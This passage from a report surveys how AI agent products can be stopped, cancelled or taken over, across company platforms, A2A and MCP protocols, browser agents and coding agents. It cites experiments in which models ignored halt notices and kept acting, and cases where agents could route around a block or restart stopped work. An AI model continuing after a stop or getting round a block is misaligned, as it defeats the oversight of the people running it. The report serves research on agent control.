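| Salesforce, declining an action (December 2025) | The user whom the agent asks | Continues without that action | Continues | No, only one action |
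| MuleSoft, quarantine (undated) | Administrators with the required permissions | Stops at the next model request | Stops | Only according to the blog post |
| IBM, cancel a run by its ID (March 2026) | Programs with an access token | Presumably stops | Continues | Yes |

Most controls for whole agents require an administrator, but the employees handling the requests are often the first to notice a problem. In ServiceNow, those employees can at least cancel the workflow on their own record. With MuleSoft's quarantine, they would have to contact someone with the right permissions and tell them which agent to block.

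### Sending a stop to another company's server

An agent may hand part of its work to software that another company runs, often through one of two shared protocols. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use outside tools and data. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products supported MCP and that six, all company platforms, supported A2A. ServiceNow, Microsoft, Salesforce and IBM supported both.

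Stopping the local agent stops the remote work only if the local harness sends a cancellation message and the other company's server acts on it. The rules below come from version 0.3 of the A2A specification and the November 2025 version of the MCP specification. Later versions may differ, and the two companies may be running different versions.

| Message | What the sender supplies | What the receiver has to do | What the sender learns |
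|---|---|---|---|
| A2A `tasks/cancel` | The task's ID | Try to cancel, with no guarantee of success | The task's new status, or an error |
| MCP `notifications/cancelled` | The request's ID and, optionally, a reason | Should stop, but may ignore the message in some cases | Nothing |
| MCP `tasks/cancel` (experimental) | The task's ID | Must mark the task as cancelled and should try to stop it | The task's status, or an error |

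Suppose a company's purchasing agent uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent to reserve 40 laptops. The supplier's server gives the task an ID. When a manager cancels the purchase, the purchasing company's harness sends `tasks/cancel` with that ID.

If the cancellation works, the server returns the task with the status `canceled`. If the reservation has already gone through, or the supplier's software cannot stop it at that stage, the server returns an error indicating that it cannot cancel the task. The harness can then notify the manager that the laptops may still be on order. If the connection fails and no reply arrives, the harness can request the task's status later.

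A task can be marked `canceled` while its effects remain. The supplier's agent might have reserved 25 laptops before it stopped, and the protocol does not require it to release them. It may also have asked a delivery company's agent for a quote, and whether that request ends too depends on how the supplier built its software.

MCP's ordinary cancellation gives the sender less information. Suppose the purchasing agent calls a tool on an MCP server to search ten years of invoices. To cancel the search, the harness can send a `notifications/cancelled` message with the request's ID. The server should then stop the search and send no result, but it may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the ID, has already finished the search or cannot cancel it.

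The server doesn't reply to a notification in any of these cases, so a lack of further messages doesn't show whether the search has stopped. The harness should also discard any late result, so the model won't receive it even if the server completes the search. An interface that displayed "Search cancelled" would be accurate about the conversation, but the server might still be running the search.

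MCP's November 2025 version added tasks, an experimental feature for long jobs. A request to cancel a task does get a reply, but the server must mark the task as cancelled before replying, and the specification only recommends that it try to stop the work. The task keeps the status `cancelled` even if the work later finishes. If the tool was deleting old invoices, the purchasing company could be told the task was cancelled while the deletions continued. OpenClaw, by comparison, can report how many subagents it failed to stop because its own harness runs them.

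Under the November 2025 rules, an MCP server should not treat a lost connection as a cancellation, because connections also drop by accident. So if an administrator kills the purchasing agent's process before its harness sends a cancellation message, the invoice search may continue.

A company-wide kill switch can create the same problem. MuleSoft's blog post describes a "hard stop" that blocks an agent from reaching its models and other agents in the network. If the block also covers cancellation messages, the purchasing agent could no longer tell the supplier to stop. If an incident involves another company, the administrator might do better to cancel the remote tasks first, unless the agent is doing so much damage that a few seconds matter. The gateway could send the cancellations itself before blocking the agent, but it would need a record of every remote task the agent had started.

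## Browser agents: stopping one task, one tab or every task

A browser agent uses web pages as a person would, by clicking links, typing and filling in forms. Most of the changes it makes are on other companies' servers, and ordinary web pages have no equivalent of the cancellation messages in A2A or MCP. In late 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity offered browser agents, with Perplexity's in its own browser, Comet.

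Some of these products let the user take over the browser as well as stop the agent. During a takeover, the agent pauses and the user works in its browser, for example to enter a password or correct a form, before handing control back.

### Whether Comet and Browser Use still lack controls

Staufer and colleagues reported that, at the end of 2025, Comet and the open-source agent Browser Use gave users no way to get involved during a run. In the next sentence, they make the weaker claim that users "cannot easily intervene or steer the agent until it finishes".

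The online entry for Comet in the AI Agent Index contradicts the paper, stating that the "User can pause/stop the agent at any time". The paper's finding may be only that users could not give the agent new instructions, but pausing it is also a form of involvement, so the finding on Comet was doubtful even for 2025.

TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* reported in November 2025 that Comet's agent now asked for permission before acting directly in the browser. The Technology Express' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards* describes controls for stopping the agent or giving it more guidance, and says the agent pauses before logins and purchases. It is unclear whether the stop control covers one tab, one task or every task.

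The finding on Browser Use describes the product as of December 2025, so it may be out of date. Because the harness is open source, someone running it on their own computer could at least kill its process, as Summer Yue did with OpenClaw.

### Stopping, taking over and resuming

In auto browse, the agent in Google's Chrome browser, the Stop button applies to one task. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, in a copy from 26 August 2026, says that closing the task's tab also stops the task. The user can pause the task by clicking "Take over task" on that tab, and resume it by clicking "Resume" or "Give back task" in the chat.

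Auto browse can work on several tasks at once. Google's instructions are for stopping "a task", so Stop probably leaves the others running, but Google does not specify this.

Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer jobs that can involve email, files and websites, can use auto browse for the web part. When it does, Stop in the Chrome side panel ends only the browsing, according to Google. Gemini may then continue in a remote browser, switch to another tool or abandon the task. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click Stop in Spark's text box.

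Both buttons are called Stop, but the one beside the web page has the narrower scope. It makes the harness end the browsing, but whether the task continues depends on the model. A user who clicks it because the agent is filling in the wrong form could therefore find the agent filling in the same form on another machine. Labels such as "Stop browsing" and "Cancel task" would make it clear which button to press.

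Taking over Spark's remote browser requires more steps than pressing Stop in the text box, so Stop is the better choice for someone in a hurry. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* (copy of 24 August 2026), the user opens the task's work panel, clicks "Remote browser", moves the pointer over the browser and clicks "Take over task" twice.

Google also says that turning Spark off pauses all tasks and schedules, and that turning it back on resumes them automatically. A user who turned Spark off because of one bad task would therefore have to stop that task soon after turning Spark back on. Turning Spark off also deletes the remote browser's data, including saved sign-ins, so the user may have to sign in again before some of the other tasks can continue. Google does not specify whether a task finishes its current action before pausing.

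OpenAI replaced its browser products during 2026. It planned to shut down its Atlas browser on 9 August, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. By 5 September, its *ChatGPT agent* page described the agent as no longer available and directed users to ChatGPT Work, which has a browser on a remote computer.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, in a copy from 28 November 2026, advises users to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information, but doesn't name a button for doing so. To take over the browser, the user asks ChatGPT, which replies with a link to it. If ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the user to take over.

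The older agent had a menu item for taking over, so its users did not have to ask the model. With the cloud browser, users ask to take over by sending an ordinary message. OpenAI does not say how soon ChatGPT reads that message during a task, or whether ChatGPT keeps clicking until the user opens the link.

A takeover can also fail. OpenAI says the older agent sometimes had to restart the run after the user returned control. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (August 2026) reports that the reviewer sometimes couldn't take over the cloud browser because the interface had frozen.

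When OpenAI launched the older ChatGPT agent in 2025, users could pause it, ask for a progress summary, or stop it and receive partial results, according to *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. ChatGPT Work may offer the same controls, but the cloud browser page does not mention them.

Claude can browse either through Claude in Chrome, an extension that works in the user's own browser, or through a separate browser built into the Claude desktop app. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* (copy of 24 November 2026) describes no button for stopping, pausing or taking over. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* (copy of 25 November 2026) advises users to stop the task "if something looks off" but doesn't name a control for doing so. There may well be a button on the screen, but these pages don't explain its scope.

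Users of Claude in Chrome can click in the same browser as the agent. Anthropic does not say whether Claude waits when they do, so the user and Claude could both edit the same form.

Anthropic's clearest documented control covers a single action. According to the *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* (copy of 30 August 2026), in manual mode Claude pauses before each action and the user chooses Allow or Deny. In automatic mode, the default in the side panel, Claude asks only when its safety review requires it. In "Skip all approvals" mode, it never pauses to ask.

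| Control | Documented scope | Can the work resume? | Date of page copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google auto browse, Stop | One task, presumably | Not stated | 26 August 2026 |
| Google auto browse, "Take over task" | One task | Yes, when the user gives it back | 26 August 2026 |
| Google Spark, Stop in the Chrome side panel | Browsing only | Gemini may continue by another route | 26 August 2026 |
| Google Spark, Stop in the text box | The whole task | Not stated | 26 August 2026 |
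| Google Spark, turning Spark off | All Spark tasks and schedules | Yes, automatically when Spark is on again | 24 August 2026 |
| OpenAI cloud browser, stopping the task | The task, but no control named | Not stated | 28 November 2026 |
| OpenAI cloud browser, takeover link | The browser; effect on other work not stated | Not stated for a takeover the user requests | 28 November 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome, Deny | One action | Not stated | 30 August 2026 |
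| Claude's built-in browser, stopping the task | The task, but no control named | Not stated | 25 November 2026 |

### Several tabs for one task

Closing a tab may not stop a browser agent's task, though a tab seems like a natural unit to stop because the user can see and close it. An agent comparing prices may need several tabs for one task, and if the user closes one, the agent might just reopen the page.

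In its rule about closing "the task tab", Google assumes each task has one. Auto browse puts an icon on the tab it is using, but Google also says auto browse works across the user's open tabs. Google does not specify what happens if a task has used three tabs and the user closes one without the icon.

Claude in Chrome puts the tabs it opens in a coloured group, and the user can drag other tabs into the group to let Claude work with them too. The group shows which pages the agent is using, so it could be a good basis for a stop control. Anthropic does not say whether closing the group ends the task, or whether dragging a tab out prevents Claude from using it.

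ChatGPT can also move between several tabs during one task in the desktop app, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* (copy of 21 July 2026). Here too, OpenAI does not say what happens if the user closes one of the tabs.

### Work that continues after the window closes

A task in OpenAI's cloud browser can continue after the user closes the window, leaves the conversation, closes the computer or turns off the phone. It pauses only when ChatGPT needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

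These rules can change quickly. According to a 22 July 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task stopped if a website required a sign-in. By November, it paused instead and could continue once the user had signed in.

Closing a laptop to stop a purchase may not stop Spark. Spark needs the computer awake to use the local browser, but it might switch to a remote browser if the computer becomes unavailable before the task is finished. The user could then lose sight of the agent while it keeps working. If the remote browser isn't signed in to the same sites, the task would halt at the sign-in page until the user took over.

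Claude in Chrome keeps working when the user switches tabs, as long as Chrome is open. The built-in browser needs the desktop app to be open and online. Closing Chrome or the desktop app, whichever the agent is using, should therefore end the browsing, but the session runs in the cloud and can continue without that browser.

Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* (copy of 12 August 2026) gives the example of collecting invoices from several websites into a spreadsheet. If the user closed Chrome halfway, Claude might still be able to work on the spreadsheet. It might also continue browsing, because Claude switches to the other browser when the preferred one is unavailable, unless the user named a specific browser. Anthropic does not specify whether Claude also switches when a browser closes mid-task.

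### Schedules that start the task again

Stopping a task's current run may not cancel its later runs, as with the triggers on company platforms. Spark can run a task at set times, when a certain email arrives or when there is news on a topic. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* (copy of 29 July 2026), users can have up to 50 active schedules and can pause, resume or delete each one. Deleting a task's thread deletes all the schedules in it.

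Google does not specify whether pressing Stop during a scheduled run also pauses the schedule, or whether pausing the schedule ends a run in progress. A user who wants to end the current run and prevent later ones should therefore press Stop and pause the schedule.

Turning off the computer may not stop a schedule. The July page says Spark runs in the cloud and keeps working when the user's device is off, but the August page says schedules do not run when the device is off. The August page also warns that the user may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline.

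ChatGPT can start tasks in response to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. OpenAI's *Tasks in ChatGPT* (copy of 26 August 2026) directs users to a "Scheduled" page to pause or delete them. The cloud browser page does not explain whether stopping a run affects its schedule.

Claude in Chrome users can schedule a saved prompt to run daily, weekly, monthly or annually by clicking a clock icon in the extension's panel. Anthropic's introduction to the extension explains how to create a schedule but not how to pause or cancel one.

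### A hotel booking that the user wants to stop

Suppose an agent is comparing three hotels, each in its own tab. It has just submitted a booking in the third tab when the user notices that the dates are wrong. The table shows what happens to the rest of the task. None of the stop controls cancels the submitted booking.

| Product | Stop the task | Take over | Close the booking tab |
|---|---|---|---|
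| Google auto browse | Comparison ends | Comparison pauses until the user gives the task back | Task stops if this is the task tab; otherwise not stated |
| Google Spark in the user's Chrome | Side panel: browsing ends, but Gemini may continue another way. Text box: whole task ends | Comparison pauses until the user gives the task back | Not stated whether Spark continues in a remote browser |
| OpenAI cloud browser | Comparison presumably ends; control not stated | User controls the browser; not stated whether ChatGPT waits | Not stated; closing the ChatGPT window leaves the task running |
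| Claude in Chrome | Comparison presumably ends; control not stated | No takeover documented | Not stated; Claude may continue in the other tabs |

None of these controls cancels the booking. When the agent clicked the button, the browser sent the dates and the guest's name to the hotel, which created a reservation in its own system. Stopping the agent prevents further clicks, and closing the tab removes the page from the user's screen. To cancel the reservation, the user or the agent has to ask the hotel, which may refuse or charge a fee.

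If the user closes the tab just after the click, the request might not reach the hotel. The user cannot tell from the closed tab whether it did.

The products help users more before the agent submits the form, when it can still ask them first. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks for approval in the chat before actions such as confirming a booking. Google designed auto browse to ask before submitting web forms, and a screenshot in Google's *The new era of browsing* shows Gemini asking the user to take over an Expedia booking. Anthropic says Claude asks before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as purchases.

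These checks can fail. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and Claude does not pause to ask in its "Skip all approvals" mode. The user might also approve the booking without noticing the dates. After that, a stop control helps only if the user presses it before the agent submits the form.

After the agent has submitted the form, taking over in auto browse is probably the best of the three actions. It pauses the comparison and keeps the page open, so the user can note the booking number and look for the cancellation terms. Closing the tab could hide both.

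With Spark, pressing Stop in the side panel could also lead to a duplicate booking. If the page had not yet shown a confirmation, Gemini might treat the booking as unfinished and submit it again from the remote browser. Google does not specify whether Gemini would check for the first booking. The user can avoid this risk by pressing Stop in Spark's text box instead.

The booking may have gone through even if the page is blank. In July, OpenAI listed a known fault in which the cloud browser's final screenshot could appear blank even though the task had completed, and advised users to check the result before trying again. Here, the user could look for a confirmation email or call the hotel.

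## What the model still has to interpret after a scoped stop

Most of the products covered so far have at least one stop control that works without the model. These controls differ a good deal in what they halt and what they report afterwards. The table compares the main stop control in four products and also shows how to cancel a single subagent.

| Main stop control | Background subagents | Background commands | Queued messages | How to cancel one subagent | Reporting |
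|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, `/stop` (October 2026) | Stop | Continue if the agent set `background: true` | Removed | Stop button on its page | Counts of subagents stopped and not stopped |
| Claude Code, Esc (November 2026) | Presumably continue | Presumably continue | Sent at once | `x` on its row | No list of what continues |
| Codex in the terminal, Esc (mid-2026) | Presumably continue | Continue | Not documented | Ask the main agent | Turn gets the status `interrupted` |
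| Devin in the terminal, Esc (March 2026) | Presumably continue | Not documented | Not documented | `x` in the panel | Not documented |

The table omits company platforms and browser agents because most of their controls apply to a whole workflow or task, and their makers publish little about any subagents inside it.

A report that a stop succeeded may only mean that the harness accepted the order. According to Docker's *Background agents* (copy of August 2026), a stopped task in its agent software can still show `done: false` while it shuts down. If the main agent starts new work on the same files before the shutdown finishes, two agents could overwrite each other's edits.

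In Slack, clicking stop ends any message the agent is still writing to the screen. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped* (copy of August 2026), the developer's app must then stop its other work, clean up, confirm this to the user and change the session's status. If the developer forgets to stop the other work, a search or a file upload continues after messages stop appearing in the conversation.

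### The case that explicit scope is enough

When a stop has an explicit scope, the harness identifies the target and ends its run. The run ends even if the main agent's model can't determine why subagent A stopped. On this view, permissions determine what the main agent can do next, and the harness enforces those too.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how much it helps to take the decision to stop away from the model. Six models worked on a mock task with tools, and a tool result partway through contained a halt notice in a fixed format. In one condition, the harness scanned every tool result and ended the run when it found the notice. In the other, the model had to read the notice and stop by itself.

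The harness stopped all 120 runs in which it enforced the stop. In the 120 runs without enforcement, the models stopped in 28 and took 195 further actions in total after the notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28 stops, so the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100 runs.

As Munirathinam points out, the software could hardly fail to end a loop once it had found the notice, so the harness's perfect score confirms only that the code worked. The models' low score is hard to apply to a user's typed "stop" because attackers hide instructions in tool output, and a model that ignores a command there may be behaving sensibly.

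An earlier experiment in the same paper comes closer to a typed stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, ran a series of commands to check a server's health. After the first or second command, the researcher put the halt notice in the command's output or sent it as a message in the conversation. The models stopped in none of the 40 trials. In the 20 trials with a conversation message, they mentioned the halt every time, but only after running about 2.5 more commands on average. When the notice was in the command's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, so the result depends heavily on the model, and newer models may do better.

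These experiments support having the harness enforce a stop. They do not test scoped stops, because each run had a single agent and could only be stopped as a whole.

Enforcement also depends on what the harness can stop, however clearly the stop button is labeled. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the controls in several frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. CrewAI 1.15.28 had time and iteration limits but no way to stop or cancel a run. OpenAI's Agents SDK 0.24.0 could cancel a run, but a synchronous tool, which holds up the program until it finishes, would still run to the end.

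### When the scope differs from what the user wants

Let S be the set of work that a control halts, and I the set of work that the user wants halted. A button with a precise label fixes S. It does not make S equal to I, and two errors are possible:

- The control stops too much. This is the work in S but not in I, written S ∖ I.
- The control stops too little. This is the work in I but not in S, written I ∖ S.

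In the standing example, suppose the user wants to end the research, so I contains A and its subagent A1.

| Control | S | Stopped by mistake, S ∖ I | Missed, I ∖ S |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, cancel A by its run ID | A, A1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenClaw, `/stop` | Edit, A, A1, B, changelog request | Edit, B, changelog request | Nothing |
| Devin, `x` on A, if the stop does not cascade | A | Nothing | A1 |
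| Claude Code, Esc | Edit | Edit | A, A1 |

Esc stops both too much and too little, although its documentation describes its scope clearly. Whether a control stops the right things also depends on the user's purpose. Even `/stop` can stop too little if the user wants to free the test server's network port.

The two errors rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that the user wants a certain piece of work to stop, h the harm if it wrongly continues, and r the cost of restarting it if it wrongly stops. Stopping it is the better choice when

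p × h > (1 − p) × r.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that "stop" covers a subagent that is deleting mail. Recovering the mail would take 300 minutes, and restarting the subagent would take 10. The expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes from letting it continue and 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes from stopping it, so the harness should stop it. For a test server that would cause at most a minute's nuisance, with the same 20% chance and restart time, the expected loss is 0.2 minutes from letting it continue and 8 minutes from stopping it, so the harness should leave it running.

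The best argument for giving the model some role is that it could take account of what the agents are doing at the time, whereas a button's designer has to choose one scope for every user and situation. The model could also get the scope badly wrong.

The scope of a stop can include work that does not exist yet. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a device schedule with an error in it, an assistant read the schedule and controlled a lamp, and a third agent ran other devices without using the schedule. When an alert arrived 15 seconds after the assistant began work, it was too late for blocking the planner's output to help. The assistant still sent 13 faulty lamp commands per run, as many as when nobody intervened. Across their workflows, only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions was already waiting to run when the alert arrived, so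 cancelling the waiting actions would have prevented only that one.

Zhan and colleagues built a harness that logs what each agent reads and uses those records to work out a wider scope. When someone flags a faulty output, the harness traces every agent and action the output has reached, pauses those agents and blocks their outgoing actions. In the smart-home test, this prevented all the faulty lamp commands and left the third agent running. The harness could carry out an order such as "stop everything that used this schedule", which no user could have turned into a list of agents in time.

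The tracing system did not always improve on a simpler stop. With the late alert, stopping the assistant's whole team also prevented the faulty lamp commands and spared the third agent. In other workflows, some built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph, another framework, let no faulty action through, but the tracing system kept 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than they did. The system failed in a test with 63 agents. Its central log fell behind, so only 1 of 22 runs had no harmful action after the alert. The system also can track what an agent has read but not whether the agent used it. In a trial with three coding agents, it marked 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as affected because of 3 outdated texts.

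### "Stop contacting customers"

A user may describe what should stop without naming an agent. Suppose a company finds that its price list is wrong. A sales agent is emailing offers, a support agent is answering questions and filing bug reports, and a billing agent sends an invoice whenever it closes an order. The manager types "stop contacting customers".

No set of agents matches this instruction. Stopping all three also ends the bug reports and the closing of orders, while stopping only the sales agent lets wrong invoices go out. It is also unclear whether the manager wants to hold back a password reset that a customer is waiting for, or a calendar invitation that automatically sends an email.

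The best solution is to block the action and leave the agents running. In Zhan and colleagues' system, each permission combines a type of action with a target. In the smart-home test, one setting removed only the permission to command the lamp, so the assistant could still reply to users. A company could likewise have a "Block all messages to customer addresses" switch. A gateway would apply it to email, chat and invoices, so the models would not have to interpret what counts as contact.

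Some frameworks already let developers intercept an action. AutoGen 0.7.5 can drop a message between agents before delivery, and CrewAI can run a check before each tool call. However, the call still goes ahead after some errors in CrewAI's check, so a block could fail without anyone noticing.

A block like this works only if the company has a list of customer addresses and routes every tool that can reach a customer through the gateway. The billing agent's model also has to decide what to do when the block stops its invoice. It could hold the order, or close it and leave the invoice unsent. It might also ask a colleague to forward the invoice, which would defeat the stop. The agents therefore need the stop instruction in words as well as the block, so that their models don't look for another route.

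### Replacing a cancelled subagent

When the user cancels A, the main agent still has an edit to finish and may still need the research. Its model can start a new subagent with the same task, do the research itself or continue without it. The right choice depends on why the user cancelled A, but pressing `x` doesn't convey the reason. If the research cost too much, a replacement would repeat the problem. If A was reading the documentation for the wrong version of the library, the user probably wants a replacement with better instructions.

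*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a model may have a lot to decide after a scoped stop. A manager model assigns subtasks of a computer task to other agents and can cancel those subtasks. Cancelling a subtask kills its process and puts a "[CANCELLED]" marker where its result should be, but later subtasks that depended on the result still run. Under its instructions, the manager should also remove the cancelled subtask from the final step so that the agent writing the answer does not see the marker. At the next planning stage, the manager may change the cancelled subtask or remove it.

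In that system, the manager model ordered the cancellation, so it has the reason. When a user cancels A, the main agent has to infer the reason and might mistake the stop for a crash. Restarting failed work is often correct. *HearthNet* (2026) describes a smart-home system in which, if an agent stops responding mid-job, the coordinating agent reissues the unfinished tasks, provided another agent can do them and current policy still allows it. Applying that rule to a subagent that the user stopped on purpose would undo the stop.

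The harness therefore has to show the model what happened and who caused it. One of Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code lists a fix for stop notifications that did not correctly identify who had stopped an agent. The same update replaced "came to rest" with "finished" or "stopped", since the old wording did not indicate whether the subagent had completed its task.

Claude Code also had a bug that brought stopped agents back without the user's consent. Anthropic describes background agents "resurrecting after being stopped" and says that a stop from the tasks panel is now permanent. However, the November 2026 documentation describes ways a stopped subagent can resume.

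A stop control could let the user give the reason in the same key press by offering "Stop, don't retry" and "Stop and try differently". Munirathinam's halt notice has a field for the reason, with values such as `budget-exceeded` and `compromise-suspected`. If the user chose "don't retry", the harness could block A from restarting and require approval for any new subagent until the turn ends.

This rule is too broad, because the main agent might need a new subagent for something unrelated. Under a narrower rule, a model would have to recognise that "survey the library's functions" is A's old research task in different words, since that is a judgement about meaning. The harness also cannot easily prevent the main agent from doing the research itself with its ordinary reading tools.

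### What "continue" brings back

A user might stop everything, read the code and then type "continue". They may want to resume only the edit, the edit and the tests, or all the work, including the research they found too expensive. The conversation still contains the old plan, so a model that follows that plan literally could restart the research.

The message may not come from the user. Anthropic fixed a fault in which Claude Code sent certain background agents the message "Continue from where you left off" after every automatic update. In the same version, it fixed a fault in which moving the main conversation to the background could start a stray subagent that ran the conversation again. A model that receives "continue" in such a case has no good reason to treat it as anything other than a real instruction.

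*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models adjust a plan after an interruption. The researchers interrupted the agent 60% of the way through each of 165 tasks on test websites, such as an online shop and a map. Each interruption added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. None ordered the agent to stop, but withdrawing a detail resembles a partial stop because part of the old request no longer applies.

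The six models tested were from 2025. When the interruption added a requirement, success within 30 further actions ranged from about 23% for Mistral Large 3 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models did use the new information, since Opus completed only 22 of the 165 tasks (13%) without it. A common failure was continuing to act on an outdated assumption. In one map task, the user changed the starting point of a journey. One agent acknowledged the change but left the old address in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route.

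Cancelling a subagent could have a similar effect. The main agent might treat the research as over but still follow a plan that depends on receiving its results. Zou and colleagues did not test this, and newer models may handle it better.

A good harness would distinguish cancelled work from paused work. "Continue" would resume the work the user had paused, and restarting cancelled work would need a separate action, such as ticking A in a list titled "Restart cancelled work". OpenClaw already makes this distinction after a restart.

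The harness also has to block late output from the old plan. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) gives the example of a user who interrupts a coding agent to tell it to keep an existing programming interface. The harness replaces the plan, and the server then withdraws the old plan's permission to affect the application or the new plan. Output already written for the old plan never reaches the user, although the server can reuse work that both plans share. This prevents leftover output from reviving the old plan, but if the user types only "continue", the model must still decide what the new plan contains unless the user interface asks.

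### Cleaning up half-finished changes

A stop can leave the work in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. The main agent may have renamed a function in three of five files, so the program no longer runs. Restoring the files requires more actions, but the user has just ordered the agent to stop.

Munirathinam's specification for the halt notice includes an exception meant for this situation. An agent that receives the notice must issue no further commands, but it may complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". For the rename, the minimal step could be to restore three files or to change the other two. Changing the other two is shorter, but it completes the edit that the user wanted to stop.

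With a scoped stop, the harness can avoid the question by ending the run at once and restoring a saved copy of the files. This is a good default for files that only the agent has changed. If the user fixed a typo in a file during the agent's edit, restoring the saved copy would remove that fix too.

Saved copies don't cover what *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls the outside world, such as mailboxes and payment systems. An agent restored from a copy made before it sent an email has no record of sending it, but the recipient still has the email. If the agent resumes, it may send it again.

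For such effects, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes pairing each tool that changes something with a compensating action that reverses the change, where one exists. The harness would return the agent to the earlier point and then run these actions, such as releasing a reservation for 25 laptops. The developer writes them in advance, so the model doesn't have to devise them during an incident. A sent email can't be reversed, and a payment may be reversible for a fee.

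The harness may also have no record of whether an action went through. According to *Work Agents* (2026), an outside action can complete before the agent has stored the confirmation, so when the agent resumes, it should check what actually happened before it retries or repairs anything. Running an interrupted database script again could duplicate customer records. Deleting the records is no safer, because if the database never saved them, the deletion would fail or remove older records with the same names. A read-only check is usually safe, and the harness can run it automatically if the developer has provided one. Otherwise, the model has to work out what to look for.

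Two buttons, "Stop and keep changes" and "Stop and undo", would handle most ordinary cases in a coding agent. The second should list what it cannot undo, because a user may assume that "undo" also applies to emails the agent has already sent.

### Choosing a control under time pressure

Scoped controls shift work to the user, who has to find a button that stops roughly what they want stopped. To choose it, they need to know which agent is causing the trouble, whether it has subagents, and which screen they are on. Someone watching their inbox disappear, as Summer Yue was, has a few seconds to work this out.

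The shortcuts for stop controls can also change. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) gives Ctrl+F as the shortcut for killing all agents in Claude Code on 25 February 2026. By May, it was Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, pressed twice. A user who had learned the February shortcut would have had to look up the new one in the middle of a problem.

Users also get limited practice stopping agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Corrections after the agent had finished were far more common, following roughly 46% of prompts. Most users probably learn to use Esc from these interruptions, but few will often need to cancel a single nested subagent. The figures do not show how often an interruption stopped what the user meant to stop.

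Other user studies cover related questions. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people take over from a web agent, how many steps they perform and whether the agent acts again afterwards. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent for blind and low-vision users that pauses by itself when the user has a choice to make. Participants wanted it to stop immediately at some steps and not to interrupt routine ones. The paper suggests scoring each step so that a payment would trigger a pause more readily than scrolling. If an agent pauses before a payment, the user doesn't have to look for a stop button, but this only works for dangers that the designer foresaw or the model predicted.

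None of these experiments and user studies compares scoped controls with typed stops. A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show people a screen with the standing example, tell each person privately which work to halt, and randomly assign them a chat box, a single Stop button or a set of labelled controls. They could measure S ∖ I, I ∖ S and the time until the last unwanted action. The chat box might be more convenient but take longer to stop the unwanted work, or the labelled controls might work well only for people who had used them before.

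Until someone runs such a test, the most promising way to reduce the burden is to hold everything first and narrow the stop afterwards. Zhan and colleagues use this order inside their harness, which places broad temporary holds and lifts the unnecessary ones once it has confirmed the narrower stop. In a product, one key could hold every agent in the session and open a list of the work, with A1 shown under A. The user would then have time to choose what to cancel and what to release. The model could suggest a selection based on a typed phrase such as "just the research", and a wrong suggestion would do no harm if the user noticed it before confirming.

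Holding everything can cause a half-finished command to fail, or a website to log the agent out while the user reads the list. This usually does less harm than letting a deletion continue while the user looks for the right key.

### Emergency stops on machines

Factory machines have had to solve a similar problem, because one emergency button may have to stop a single conveyor or a whole production line. The international standard for these buttons, ISO 13850, has a clause on the "span of control" of emergency stop devices, as the contents list published by ISO (2015) shows. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of the standard, explains that the span can cover sections of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines. A summary cannot replace the wording of the clause, but it lists several requirements that are easy to compare with agent products:

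- A single human action starts the stop. Stopping everything in Claude Code while keeping the session open can take four steps. Typing `/stop` in OpenClaw takes one.

- The stop is available at all times. In Claude Code, Esc, Ctrl+C and Ctrl+D did not work while the `/share` command was uploading, until Anthropic fixed the fault.

- The stop overrides other functions. OpenClaw's check for a changed branch, which can block `/stop`, would not belong on an emergency button.

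- The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset does not restart the machine. Two agent products break this rule: Claude Code sends queued messages right after Esc, and Google's Spark resumes all its tasks when the user turns it back on.

An agent product could apply the rule about resetting to "continue". On a machine, releasing the button only makes a restart possible, and the operator then has to start the machine separately. Similarly, "continue" could reopen the conversation but leave each cancelled task stopped until it is restarted separately.

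The comparison is weaker for the span, meaning what the button stops. An engineer can decide which conveyors a button stops when installing it, and can list them on a sign that stays correct for years. An agent session can gain three subagents in a minute, and one of them may have passed a task to another company's server, which may not honor a request to cancel it. A fixed list on an agent's stop button would soon be out of date. The label has to be a rule, such as "Stop this session and everything it started", and the harness has to determine what the rule covers when the user presses the button.
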